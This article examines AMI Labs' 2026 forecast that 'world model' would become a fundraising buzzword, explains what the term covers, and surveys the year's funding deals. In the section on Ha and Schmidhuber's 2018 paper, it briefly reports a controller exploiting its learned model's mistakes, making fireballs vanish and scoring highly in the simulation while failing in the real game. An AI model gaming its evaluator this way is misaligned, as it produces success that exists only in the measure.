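# The March 2026 forecast from Yann LeCun's AMI Labs that every company would soon call itself a world model

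## What AMI Labs predicted in March 2026, and who said it

On 9 March 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported a forecast by Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris startup that had just raised $1.03 billion to build world models. A world model is an AI system that predicts how a situation will change, usually given some action. "My prediction is that 'world models' will be the next buzzword," LeBrun told the site. He added, "In six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." TechCrunch reported that he smiled as he spoke and distinguished AMI from those companies.

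The Substack essay *World models* attributes LeBrun's two-sentence remark to Yann LeCun, AMI's executive chairman and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and describes it as "relayed by his own CEO". But TechCrunch quotes LeBrun making the prediction as his own, in the first person.

### LeCun, LeBrun and the company

LeCun joined Meta in 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He ran it for five years and then spent seven as chief AI scientist, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. By then the company had put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, and was investing heavily in large language models.

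Large language models (LLMs), the basis of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly to predict the next piece of text. LeCun thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He explained his alternative, the world model, in a lecture on 1 April (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with such a model can plan, by which LeCun means predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. His own design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next rather than every pixel.

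LeCun told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that LeBrun sold a company to Facebook in 2015, worked alongside him there for a while and then spent seven years running Nabla, a French company that makes AI for health care (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*). LeCun named LeBrun chief executive of AMI in December 2025. LeBrun remained Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and Smith reported that Nabla would get first access to AMI's technology.

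AMI's *Official launch* (2026) puts the funding round at $1.03 billion, or about €890 million, and names five co-leads: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the Singaporean state investor Temasek also took part. The investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before their money went in, which made it worth roughly $4.5 billion on paper afterward. In December LeCun had been looking for €500 million. He told Handelsblatt that the people involved had stopped calling it a seed round, the usual name for a startup's first financing, and called it a "coconut" round instead.

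AMI dated its announcement 10 March, while TechCrunch's report is dated 9 March because of time zones. Bloomberg published *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) at 5 a.m. UTC on the 10th, which was still the evening of the 9th in California.

The investors had backed a small research group with 12 employees, according to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz in *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. AMI had no product, no revenue and no near-term prospect of either, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026), and LeCun told journalists that the first year would go entirely to research and development. The Next Web, drawing on an interview LeCun gave to AFP, reported that AMI would open discussions with corporate partners within one to two years and aimed to build "fairly universal intelligent systems" within three to five.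 But LeCun told Handelsblatt that industrial partnerships would start in the coming months. On either schedule, AMI would have little to sell by September 2026, when the six months in LeBrun's forecast ended.

### Whether LeCun made the same forecast

LeCun talked to many reporters that month, nearly always about the technology. In the Reuters interview, which Cyprus Mail (2026) carried, he described AMI's likely customers (manufacturers, automakers, aerospace and drug companies) and a possible use in Meta's smart glasses. In his WIRED interview, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*, he called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete nonsense" and set out a plan for a "universal world model" that would serve any industry. Singapore EDB, the city-state's economic development agency, quotes him on prototypes that can tell when a video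 shows something impossible, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. Metz's New York Times report quotes LeBrun, but on household robots. In January, NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) had summarized a New York Times interview in which LeCun warned of a "dead end".

The forecast that other companies would call themselves world models to raise money comes from LeCun's company. None of these accounts attributes it to LeCun himself, and no such statement by him has been found elsewhere.

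LeCun came closest to LeBrun's forecast two months later, when he said on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword" (*Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026). The episode came out on 15 May, and the Associated Press reported the remark in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026). LeCun agreed with the first half of LeBrun's forecast, but he was describing something already under way. He gave no deadline and did not mention fundraising.

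LeCun has made a much bolder forecast of his own. At a symposium at MIT in late 2025, he said that within three to five years world models would be the dominant type of AI architecture and that "nobody in their right mind" would use today's kind of LLM. Tech Brew's *Why is everyone in AI talking about world models?* (2025) repeats the remark from the Wall Street Journal. LeCun was predicting what engineers will build, while LeBrun was predicting what companies will call themselves, so either could be right and the other wrong. For example, if many companies applied the label to unchanged products, LeBrun would be right, but LeCun's forecast would be no closer to coming true.

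### LeBrun's interest in the matter

LeBrun had a stake in this market. The essay *World models* points out that the prediction came from a company that was raising a billion dollars for a world-model lab. AMI's launch notice promised "universally intelligent systems centered on world models", and co-founder Michael Rabbat is its vice president of world models. Denis Barrier, who heads the co-lead investor Cathay Innovation, said in Cathay Capital's press release, *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), that world models "represent a fundamental shift in how AI understands and interacts with reality".

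As AMI's chief executive, LeBrun gains from the prediction whether or not it comes true. It implies that the name "world model" is worth having, and it casts doubt on AMI's future competitors by suggesting that most will want the name only for the money. AMI had no product, so it could not yet set itself apart by pointing to results. But LeBrun had just finished months of fundraising and was well placed to know what investors were asking about. His interest is a reason to check the forecast against what other companies did, and to give little weight to anything AMI later says about its own foresight.

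### Three claims inside one forecast

LeBrun predicted only that companies would adopt the "world model" label. People who repeat his remark tend to confuse this with two other claims, that companies would talk about the subject and that they would change their research. His six months ended on about 9 September 2026, and another three months of evidence was available by December.

**The label claim** is LeBrun's prediction that companies will call themselves world-model companies to raise money. It would be supported if a company that had not used the term before 9 March 2026 used it afterwards in a funding announcement, a stock-market filing or a pitch that became public. The evidence would be stronger if only the description had changed, as when a maker of video generators starts calling the same generator a world model. It would count against the claim if the money went mostly to firms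 that had always used the term, or if newcomers raised money under other labels, such as "physical AI", the trade term for AI that perceives or acts in the physical world.

The label claim is hard to test, partly because LeBrun said that companies would adopt the label "to raise funding", and outsiders can seldom see why a company chose a word. Some will have chosen it because it describes what they make. The best available evidence of the funding motive is the label's appearance in a document meant for investors. Timing is also a problem, because funding rounds take months to negotiate. A company that announced a round in April 2026 had probably made its pitch before LeBrun spoke, and a round announced in October may rest on a pitch from July. Deals announced in the first weeks after the forecast are therefore weak support for it, while those announced shortly after 9 September should count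 somewhat in its favour. If the label spread widely only towards December, LeBrun was right about the trend but expected it too early.

The **talk claim** is that companies will discuss world models in interviews, at conferences and in blog posts, without necessarily renaming or building anything. It is the easiest of the three claims to satisfy. A clear rise in use of the term between March and September would support it, especially among people who had not used it before. A flat level would count against it, as would a rise that faded by December because another term had replaced it.

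However, world models were already a popular topic before LeBrun called them the *next* buzzword. Almost three months earlier, on 18 December 2025, Tech Brew ran a headline about why "everyone in AI" was talking about them. By June 2026 O'Brien was reporting that a growing number of AI entrepreneurs were devoting themselves to the idea, and quoted Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the startup World Labs, calling it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". Li's complaint is good evidence that people use the term loosely, but weaker evidence that they began to do so after March, since her own company had been using the term for some time.

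The **research claim** is that companies will move people, computing power and their main training runs from LLMs to systems that predict the consequences of actions. LeBrun did not say this, though readers who know LeCun's views may well read it into his forecast. The companies that matter most for this claim are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. A flagship model built around a world model would strongly support the claim, and a large, documented transfer of staff or budget would be decent support. It would count against the claim if the labs continued to put most of their effort into bigger and better LLMs, and kept their world-model teams small or closed them.

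Six months is a short time to see such a change, since a lab that altered course in April might have nothing to show by September. December is the fairer date for judging the research claim, and even then hiring and budgets would be better evidence than finished products. Individual conversions do not settle the claim either, because the large labs can lose many researchers without changing direction. Louis Castricato, who told O'Brien that real fundamental research on LLMs was basically over, was in his eighth year of working on them when he began to feel stuck. He quit his studies at Brown University and founded Overworld, a world-model company.

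LeCun's own statements don't suggest that he expected the industry to follow him soon. "Silicon Valley is completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI," he said in a December 2025 speech quoted by Smith. In July 2026, four months into LeBrun's six-month forecast, he was still arguing at the RAISE conference that LLMs are a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He probably wouldn't have needed to make that argument if the industry had already changed direction.

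### What "every company" can mean

Taken literally, the claim that every company would soon call itself a world model is false. A single company that raised money after March 2026 without using the label is enough to refute it, and such companies are easy to find. Most companies have nothing to do with AI. Those that sell chatbots, coding tools or legal software have no use for the term, and their investors would question it. LeBrun's smile suggests that he knew he was exaggerating.

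Reading "every company" as "some companies" would make too much allowance for exaggeration. The forecast could not fail, because some companies were calling their systems world models well before it was made. A reasonable version to test is that, between 9 March and 9 September 2026, a substantial number of AI companies that had not used the term before began using it to describe themselves or their products to investors, and that these companies came from several lines of business, not only from the small circle of laboratories already working on world models.

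How many newcomers count as "substantial" is a matter of judgment. Two or three would be too few, given how many AI startups raise money in any half-year. A few dozen, spread across robotics, video, games and driving, would be hard to dismiss. It also matters whether their systems fit the definition, because LeBrun was joking about companies adopting a fashionable label that mostly didn't describe them. If all the newcomers built systems that predict the results of actions, then the field grew, which is a different and less cynical outcome than the one he described.

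### Who used the term before 9 March 2026

Only a change after that date can support LeBrun, and a good deal had happened before it. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should learn a simulated version of its environment before it tries to act in it. The companies arrived later:

- **February 2024.** OpenAI published a technical paper on its video generator Sora under the title "Video generation models as world simulators".
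- **2024.** Google DeepMind brought out Genie, which generates virtual worlds that a user can act in, and then Genie 2, which makes a 3D game from a single image. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Built In's *Move Over LLMs, World Models Are the Next Big Thing in AI* also reports the company's aim of turning Gemini, its main language model, into a world model.
- **2024.** Li co-founded World Labs. It released Marble, its first commercial world model, in November 2025.
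- **January 2025.** Nvidia launched Cosmos, a family of "world foundation models" that generate artificial scenes for training robots and self-driving cars.
- **June 2025.** Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model of the type that LeCun favors. He was one of the researchers behind it.
- **October 2025.** News came out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been hiring researchers to build world models.
- **December 2025.** Runway, which sells video generators to film studios, introduced its own family of world models.

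The list could also include Microsoft's Muse, which simulates video games, and GAIA-2, a driving simulator from the British company Wayve. Both appear in Chatellier's *From language models to world models* (2026), an overview for the French data protection regulator. Axios' *AI's next act* had already reported in November 2025 that some of the biggest names in AI were working on world models. Two months earlier, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* called every large AI lab "desperate to develop them". Quanta's description makes the research claim in particular harder to meet, since a lab that was working on world models in 2025 and still was in late 2026 has not redirected its research.

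Stretching the term was not new. Two years before LeBrun spoke, OpenAI put "world simulators" in the title of its paper on Sora. Chatellier refuses to count Sora as a world model because its videos are fixed, so a user cannot try a different action and see a different outcome.

Runway is the most instructive name on the list because it did nearly what LeBrun said companies would do. After building its reputation on serving Hollywood, it presented a line of world models to a wider range of customers, including robotics companies and game makers. Its co-founder Anastasis Germanidis told Tech Brew that world models were "really the most important problem that we need to solve". Tech Brew reported that the project had taken two years, and Germanidis said that it grew naturally out of the company's video models, so Runway was not simply borrowing a fashionable word. The move would still have clearly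 supported LeBrun's forecast if it had come in May 2026. But Runway made it in December 2025, before he made the forecast, so any money it later raised on the strength of the move is little evidence of whether he was right.

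## What the term "world model" covers

Whether Runway was right to call its new products world models depends on the definition, and the field has several. The strictest comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. It matches the one LeCun gave at Brown University, with a function, f, that turns the current state, s, and an action, a, into a predicted next state, s':

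s' = f(s, a)

The state is a full description of whatever matters for the task, such as where each object is and how fast it is moving. A robot has only camera images and sensor readings, and must estimate the state from them.

The function f only predicts outcomes. A search procedure called a planner chooses the actions. It runs candidate sequences of actions through f and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

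Suppose a cart stands at position 0 with speed 0 and must reach position 3 in two steps. Each action adds −1, 0 or +1 to its speed, and the cart then moves by its new speed. If x is the position and v the speed, the world model is f(x, v, a) = (x + v + a, v + a). Three possible actions at each of two steps make nine sequences, and four of them involve no −1:

| First action | Second action | Predicted final position | Cost (distance from 3) |
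|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The other five sequences end at position 1 or lower. Pushing twice brings the cart to position 1 at speed 1, and then to position 3 at speed 2. Pushing once gets it to 2 at best. The planner computes all this without moving the cart. But its plan is flawed because the cost depends only on position, so the cart arrives at speed 2 and will roll past the target.

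Most real problems have too many sequences to list. Ten steps with the same cart already give 59,049, and a robot arm can move by any amount in any direction, so planners test only a sample. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun and Rabbat co-wrote, uses a common method. The planner tries a batch of random sequences, keeps the best ones, draws the next batch from around them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

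The function f is easy to write down for the cart, but nobody can write it down for a kitchen or a busy street, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it from recordings.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. By 1990, Schmidhuber was writing about neural networks that model their surroundings. The current use of the name goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World models*. In the Stanford lecture *World of World Modeling*, Google DeepMind researcher Gu (2026) quotes the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who complains that control theorists had used a perfectly good term, "dynamics model", since 1960. Malik blames the newer name for the present confusion about definitions.

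Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent (a program that acts) from three parts. A vision model compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A memory model took that list and the agent's action and predicted a range of possible next lists with their probabilities, because games contain chance events. A very small controller chose the action. To get training data, the researchers let an agent play 10,000 games, taking random actions, and recorded what it did and saw.

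In a car-racing game, a controller that had only the vision model's output scored 632 on average and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. When it also had the memory model's internal state, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. The controller reacted better because it had information about what was likely to come next, but it did not search through possible futures as the cart's planner does.

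In the second, better-known experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory model's predictions, which they called a dream. They then put it in the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps, above the 750 required to solve the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits their paper as the first to make this kind of training work at scale from raw images.

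It worked only after the researchers made it harder for the controller to exploit the model's mistakes. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the dream's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was. At the lowest temperature the researchers tried, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the dream but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent acting at random. At a much higher temperature, it scored 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the real game, because the noise made the model's mistakes harder to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the general problem as an agent optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network". Any planner that searches a learned model has this problem, because it chooses plans that succeed in the model, even if they succeed only because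 the model is wrong. A convincing prediction is therefore weak evidence that a world model is useful, and a better test is whether plans made with the model work in reality.

### Four families of system

Companies now use "world model" for very different systems. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) sorts the video-based ones by whether they predict images or a latent description (the compressed list of numbers that a model computes from an image) and, independently, by how they take in actions, if they do. Adding the systems that build 3D scenes gives four families, with some overlap.

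**Interactive video generators** take a text prompt or a picture, the frames generated so far and the user's latest action, and output the next frame. Developers train them on video to predict the next frame, or a code from which software can redraw it. Google DeepMind's Genie is the best-known example. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the third version generates 24 frames a second and keeps a scene largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute.

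These systems typically fail by drifting. Each frame builds on earlier generated frames, so small errors accumulate, and a user who walks away from a castle may return to find an extra tower on it. Google introduced Genie 4 in October 2026 and acknowledges that objects and details can still drift, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026). These systems are also expensive to run. The startup Odyssey needs one Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each person using its model through its programming interface, according to Goldman's *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* (2026).

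**3D scene generators** take text, images, video or a rough layout and output a scene that a camera can move through. World Labs' Marble can output the scene as Gaussian splats, which are soft colored blobs that together look like solid objects from any angle, or as a collision mesh, which is a set of surfaces that a physics engine can use to detect contact. Developers usually train these systems to match how real or digitally modeled scenes look from several viewpoints. A shortage of suitable data is a bottleneck. World Labs estimates that 3D data with explicit geometry and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video.

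Because the geometry is in a file, a building is still there when the user turns round. Typically, the failures are geometry that looks right but has the wrong scale, or surfaces that pass through each other, and a physics engine then produces nonsense. Nothing happens in the scene, which is a deeper limitation. Chatellier describes Marble's worlds as static and unsuited to training agents, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* compares this type of world model to a Google Street View generated by a neural network. A developer can load Marble's mesh (s in the formula) into a physics engine and push things over, but the engine's hand-written rules (f) then predict what happens next.

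**JEPA-style latent predictors** never produce a picture at all. An encoder turns each image into a latent description, and a predictor takes the current description and an action and outputs the description it expects next. The training target is the description that the encoder computes from the real next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, as a squared distance:

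loss = ‖ predictor(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1) ‖²

Here z_t is the description of the image at time t and a_t is the action. If the predictor outputs (2, 5) and the description of the actual next image is (2, 4), the loss is 0² + 1² = 1. In practice, descriptions contain many more than two numbers.

This loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every image, the predictor can output (0, 0) too, and the loss is zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It also ruins planning. A JEPA planner compares the predicted description with the description of a goal image, and in a collapsed model those are identical whatever the robot does, so every plan gets the same perfect score.

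Researchers have several remedies for collapse. Meta's V-JEPA models compute the target with a second encoder, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first one's, and a "stop-gradient" prevents training from adjusting the second encoder directly to make the target easier to hit. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, since the procedure does not in general minimize any well-defined quantity. DINO-WM freezes an encoder that other researchers had already trained on images. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but the world model is limited to the features that encoder extracts. PLDM adds penalties from a method called VICReg, which discourages descriptions that barely vary from image to image or whose numbers duplicate one another. The seven terms in PLDM's loss are hard to balance.

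LeWorldModel keeps the prediction loss and adds a single penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the descriptions in a batch are from an even, many-dimensional bell curve. If the encoder gives every image the same description, the batch is a single point and the penalty is high. Because checking for a bell curve in many dimensions at once is difficult, SIGReg projects the descriptions onto 1,024 random directions and checks the one-dimensional spread along each. This is enough because a theorem guarantees that a distribution matching in every direction matches as a whole. The weight λ is 0.1 by default and is the only setting that needs much tuning.

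An encoder that has not collapsed can still discard information that a task requires, which is the typical failure of a working JEPA. If the encoder leaves out how far a gripper is open, the robot cannot pick up a box, however much it plans. Nobody can spot the omission by looking at the encoder's output, because the output is a list of numbers.

**Action-conditioned predictors for robots and cars** take recent camera images, a proposed movement and often the machine's own position, and predict what should follow, either as video or as a latent description. They are trained to match what the cameras recorded after a real movement. This family overlaps with JEPA and video generation, but is distinctive in using motor commands or routes as its actions.

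Assran and colleagues trained their robot world model in two stages. They first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. It could then fill in missing parts of a video but could not predict what a particular movement would do. Next, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for movements whose predicted outcome resembles it.

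A world model's predictions typically get worse the further ahead they reach. Assran and colleagues had to give the robot two intermediate pictures before it could pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, so they tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Carmakers and their suppliers often use such predictors to generate training data. Chatellier includes Wayve's GAIA-2 and Nvidia's Cosmos among the predictors used this way. A driving or robot system trained on that data may not itself be a world model in the strict sense. For example, a vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements and need not predict any future state.

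### The argument about pixels

LeCun argues against predicting pixels because the method that works so well for text does not carry over to video. An LLM cannot determine which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for all possible video frames, and much of the next frame cannot be worked out from the previous ones. In an example from Assran and colleagues, a model that predicts pixels has to place each blade of grass in a field, while JEPA can leave out the grass and follow a moving object. LeCun thinks choosing what to ignore is central to intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika in the journal Daedalus, he gives the example of the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas and ignores the position of every molecule in it.

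Assran and colleagues compared their model with Cosmos, which predicts pixels, on a robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, evaluating 80 candidates in each round of the search. Their model took 16 seconds and evaluated 800 per round, so it spent about 1/150 as long on each candidate. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, while Cosmos did so in none. Both models succeeded at grasping a box in 20% of trials.

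The comparison has limits. Each task had only ten trials, and the team behind JEPA adapted Cosmos for robot control, which it believed no one had reported trying before with a Cosmos model. Nvidia's engineers might have got better results. The difference in speed is so large that it probably reflects a real advantage of latent prediction for planning. The success rates are weaker evidence, and they don't show that a system trained on pixels can't learn physics. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between latent and pixel prediction as a trade-off. In its experiments, latent prediction held up better when observations were unpredictable.

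Builders of generative models reply that predicting everything forces a system to understand. Gu argues that the best prediction of some data comes from the shortest program that reproduces it. The shortest program for a video of a bouncing ball would contain the law of gravity, since storing every frame would take far more space. On this view, a video model that keeps improving has to learn physics. Gu calls video models the "missing foundation model", which reasons in space and time as LLMs do in symbols.

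A generator also needs to produce only one plausible continuation, not the full list of probabilities that LeCun says nobody can compute. A robot can practice just as well in a generated field where the grass is in the wrong place, as long as it looks like grass. Google DeepMind has tested its game-playing agent, SIMA, in worlds made by Genie 3, where the agent could pursue goals.

The two camps are closer than their argument makes them seem, because many video generators, including Cosmos, also predict in a latent space and then turn the result into images. The camps disagree about whether the latent description must hold enough information to redraw the picture. Requiring this uses some of the model's capacity on details such as grass, but without the requirement the encoder may drop something that matters later. Which problem is worse probably depends on the task. A robot that must choose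 its next movement within seconds has more reason to want a small description than a film studio does.

### The argument about the name

In August 2026, LeCun distinguished controlling a system from making "cute videos", and the computer-vision researcher Lucas Beyer objected. Control is a sensible requirement, given what happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's dream environment. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT, who sees video models as possible simulators for robots, acknowledges in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that "pixels don't control a robot".

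But a test based on control does not separate JEPA models from all others. Cosmos, a video generator, would pass, because it moved the robot's arm to a target position in 80% of trials in Assran and colleagues' experiment. V-JEPA 2 would have failed before its robot training, because it had no way to take actions into account.

World Labs uses a much broader definition, which divides world models into renderers, which output images for people to look at; simulators, which output the structure of a scene; and planners, which output actions. In this scheme, Genie 3 is a renderer, VLAs are planners, and Marble is World Labs' first step toward a simulator. World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three. This view favors its own product, which is close to a simulator, just as LeCun's emphasis on control favors AMI. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World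 through Video*, by contrast, leaves out systems built mainly on explicit 3D structure, which would exclude Marble. Gu's own definition is the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, which is close to the formula for the cart.

The broadest claim is that LLMs already contain partial world models. A system that predicts the next word of a detective story will do better if it keeps track of who is in which room, so training on text should reward that tracking. Gu's argument about short programs applies to text as much as to video. His example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI text predictor that came to track whether a passage was positive or negative without being trained to. World Labs mentions a language model that improvises a playable game. Such a model takes the situation so far and the player's move and describes the new situation, so it fits s' = f(s, a),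 with states and actions described in text. "Partial" is a fair description because LLMs learn about objects and forces largely from descriptions of them.

LeCun answers that a pure LLM does not search, because it does not compare the results of several actions and choose the best. In the conversation with Manyika, he accepts that some systems do a form of search by having an LLM propose many candidates and a second network pick the best, but he no longer counts them as pure LLMs. His objection is mostly about planning. A system could have a decent model of some part of the world but no planner that uses it, so LeCun could be right that LLMs plan poorly while Gu is right about what they have learned.

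The choice of definition decides which companies count:

| Definition of a world model | Who counts | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next state from the current state and an action | AMI, if it builds what it has announced; Google DeepMind for Genie; Wayve; the video startup Decart | World Labs for Marble's static scenes; makers of fixed video; robot companies that have only a VLA |
| Does this well enough to control a machine | AMI, on the same condition; Meta for the robot version of V-JEPA 2; Nvidia for an adapted Cosmos | Companies whose generated worlds serve only for entertainment |
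| Renders, simulates or acts in a world | All of the above, plus World Labs, makers of ordinary video generators and VLA companies | Most companies that sell only chatbots or coding tools |
| Has learned through prediction how some part of the world works | Nearly every developer of AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Hardly anyone in AI |

Under the broadest definition, LeBrun's forecast doesn't require companies to change their products, because any company with an LLM could already have claimed the name in March 2026. The strict definition is better for deciding whether a newcomer's label fits, because AMI uses it and a company can fail to meet it. But it excludes static 3D scenes, which is awkward because World Labs used the name long before LeBrun spoke and has raised roughly $1 billion, about as much as AMI, according to Goldman. Any total for investment in world models therefore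 changes by roughly $1 billion depending on whether such scenes count.

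## Money raised and paid for world-model companies

On 28 September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock, nearly four times the total of all the other deals in the table below. The table covers American and European companies that build world models or supply those that do, and leaves out AMI's own round. The last column shows whether a deal became public during the six months covered by LeBrun's forecast, from 9 March to 9 September.

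| Date (2026) | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor or buyer | Status | Inside the six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | World Labs | $1 billion | $5 billion | Investors included AMD, Nvidia and Autodesk | Raised | No, before |
| May | Reactor | Part of a $74 million total | – | – | Raised | Yes |
| June | Odyssey | $310 million | $1.45 billion | – | Raised | Yes |
| 6 July | Worldmodeldata | £7 million (about $9 million) | – | Iona Star Capital | Raised | Yes |
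| 17 September | Emulate | Up to $700 million | $3 billion or $3.7 billion before the new money | Index Ventures and Lightspeed | In talks | No, 8 days after |
| 28 September | World Labs | $8.2 billion in stock | $8.2 billion | AMD | Completed 16 November | No, 19 days after |
| 5 October | Reactor | Rest of the $74 million | – | Nvidia's venture arm and Sapphire Ventures joined | Raised | No, after |
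| 6 November | Physicl | $10 million | – | Inovia Capital | Raised | No, after |
| 23 November | Embo | $110 million | – | Andreessen Horowitz | Raised | No, after |

The deals in the six months total less than $400 million, even if Reactor had raised all of its $74 million by May. The true total is probably higher, because small rounds often get no press coverage. The period also looks quieter than it was because deals are announced some time after companies pitch them. AMD and World Labs were almost certainly talking before 9 September, and Emulate's founders, who set up their company in August, had probably made their first pitches by then.

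### How AMD came to own World Labs

Li founded World Labs at the start of 2024 with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall. Investors knew her for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures that helped other researchers build AlexNet, a forerunner of modern AI models. Feedbagel's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Launches World Labs to Advance Spatial Intelligence Technology* puts one early round at $230 million. A round in February 2026 raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*.

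Seven months later, AMD paid $8.2 billion for World Labs, 64% more than the $5 billion valuation in February. The February investors gained less if that valuation excluded the money they put in, because World Labs would then have been worth $6 billion after the investment, and AMD's price was only 37% higher than that. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, was one of those investors. Since AMD paid entirely in stock, Nvidia would have received AMD shares for any stake it still held.

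AMD and World Labs had been technical partners since 2025, working on how to train and run World Labs' models on AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. According to Li, AMD's chief executive, Su, was an early investor in World Labs. The two appeared on stage together at the CES trade show in January 2026. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) reports that the chipmaker's venture arm first invested in the startup's Series B and invested again in its latest financing.

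AMD published that article on 19 March, ten days after LeBrun's forecast, and praised "frontier world models that move beyond seeing to doing". AMD was explaining its investment in a February round for a company that had used the term for some time, so the article is not clear evidence of the trend LeBrun predicted, though it reads like an early case.

In July, World Labs bought SceniX, a robot-simulation startup co-founded by Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) is a conversation in which Yunzhu Li and World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li discuss with the investor Martin Casado why training robots may need a fundamentally different approach from training language models. The purchase brought World Labs closer to the strict definition of a world model, which Marble's motionless scenes do not meet.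 Deutscher reports that World Labs' newest model, Atlas, can simulate moving objects such as conveyor belts.

AMD described the $8.2 billion purchase mainly as a way to acquire people. According to Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026), the company said it was adding a team of researchers and model experts who would help it design hardware, software and systems around the needs of emerging models. In her statement for the press release, Su credited the team with "exceptional research leadership and model expertise" but did not use the term "world model". She did use it in a post on X, where she wrote of combining World Labs' "deep expertise in AI and world models" with AMD's strength in computing (quoted in Oreskovic, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, 2026).

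*AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026) notes that the deal is AMD's second-largest acquisition. It is far smaller than the largest, AMD's 2022 purchase of the chipmaker Xilinx, which Deutscher puts at $50 billion.

AMD announced on Monday 16 November that it had completed the purchase, seven weeks after the agreement and ahead of the end-of-year target, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to Su. Johnson and Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that the researchers will keep working on their own models and also work with AMD's engineers, so that what they learn can influence future products.

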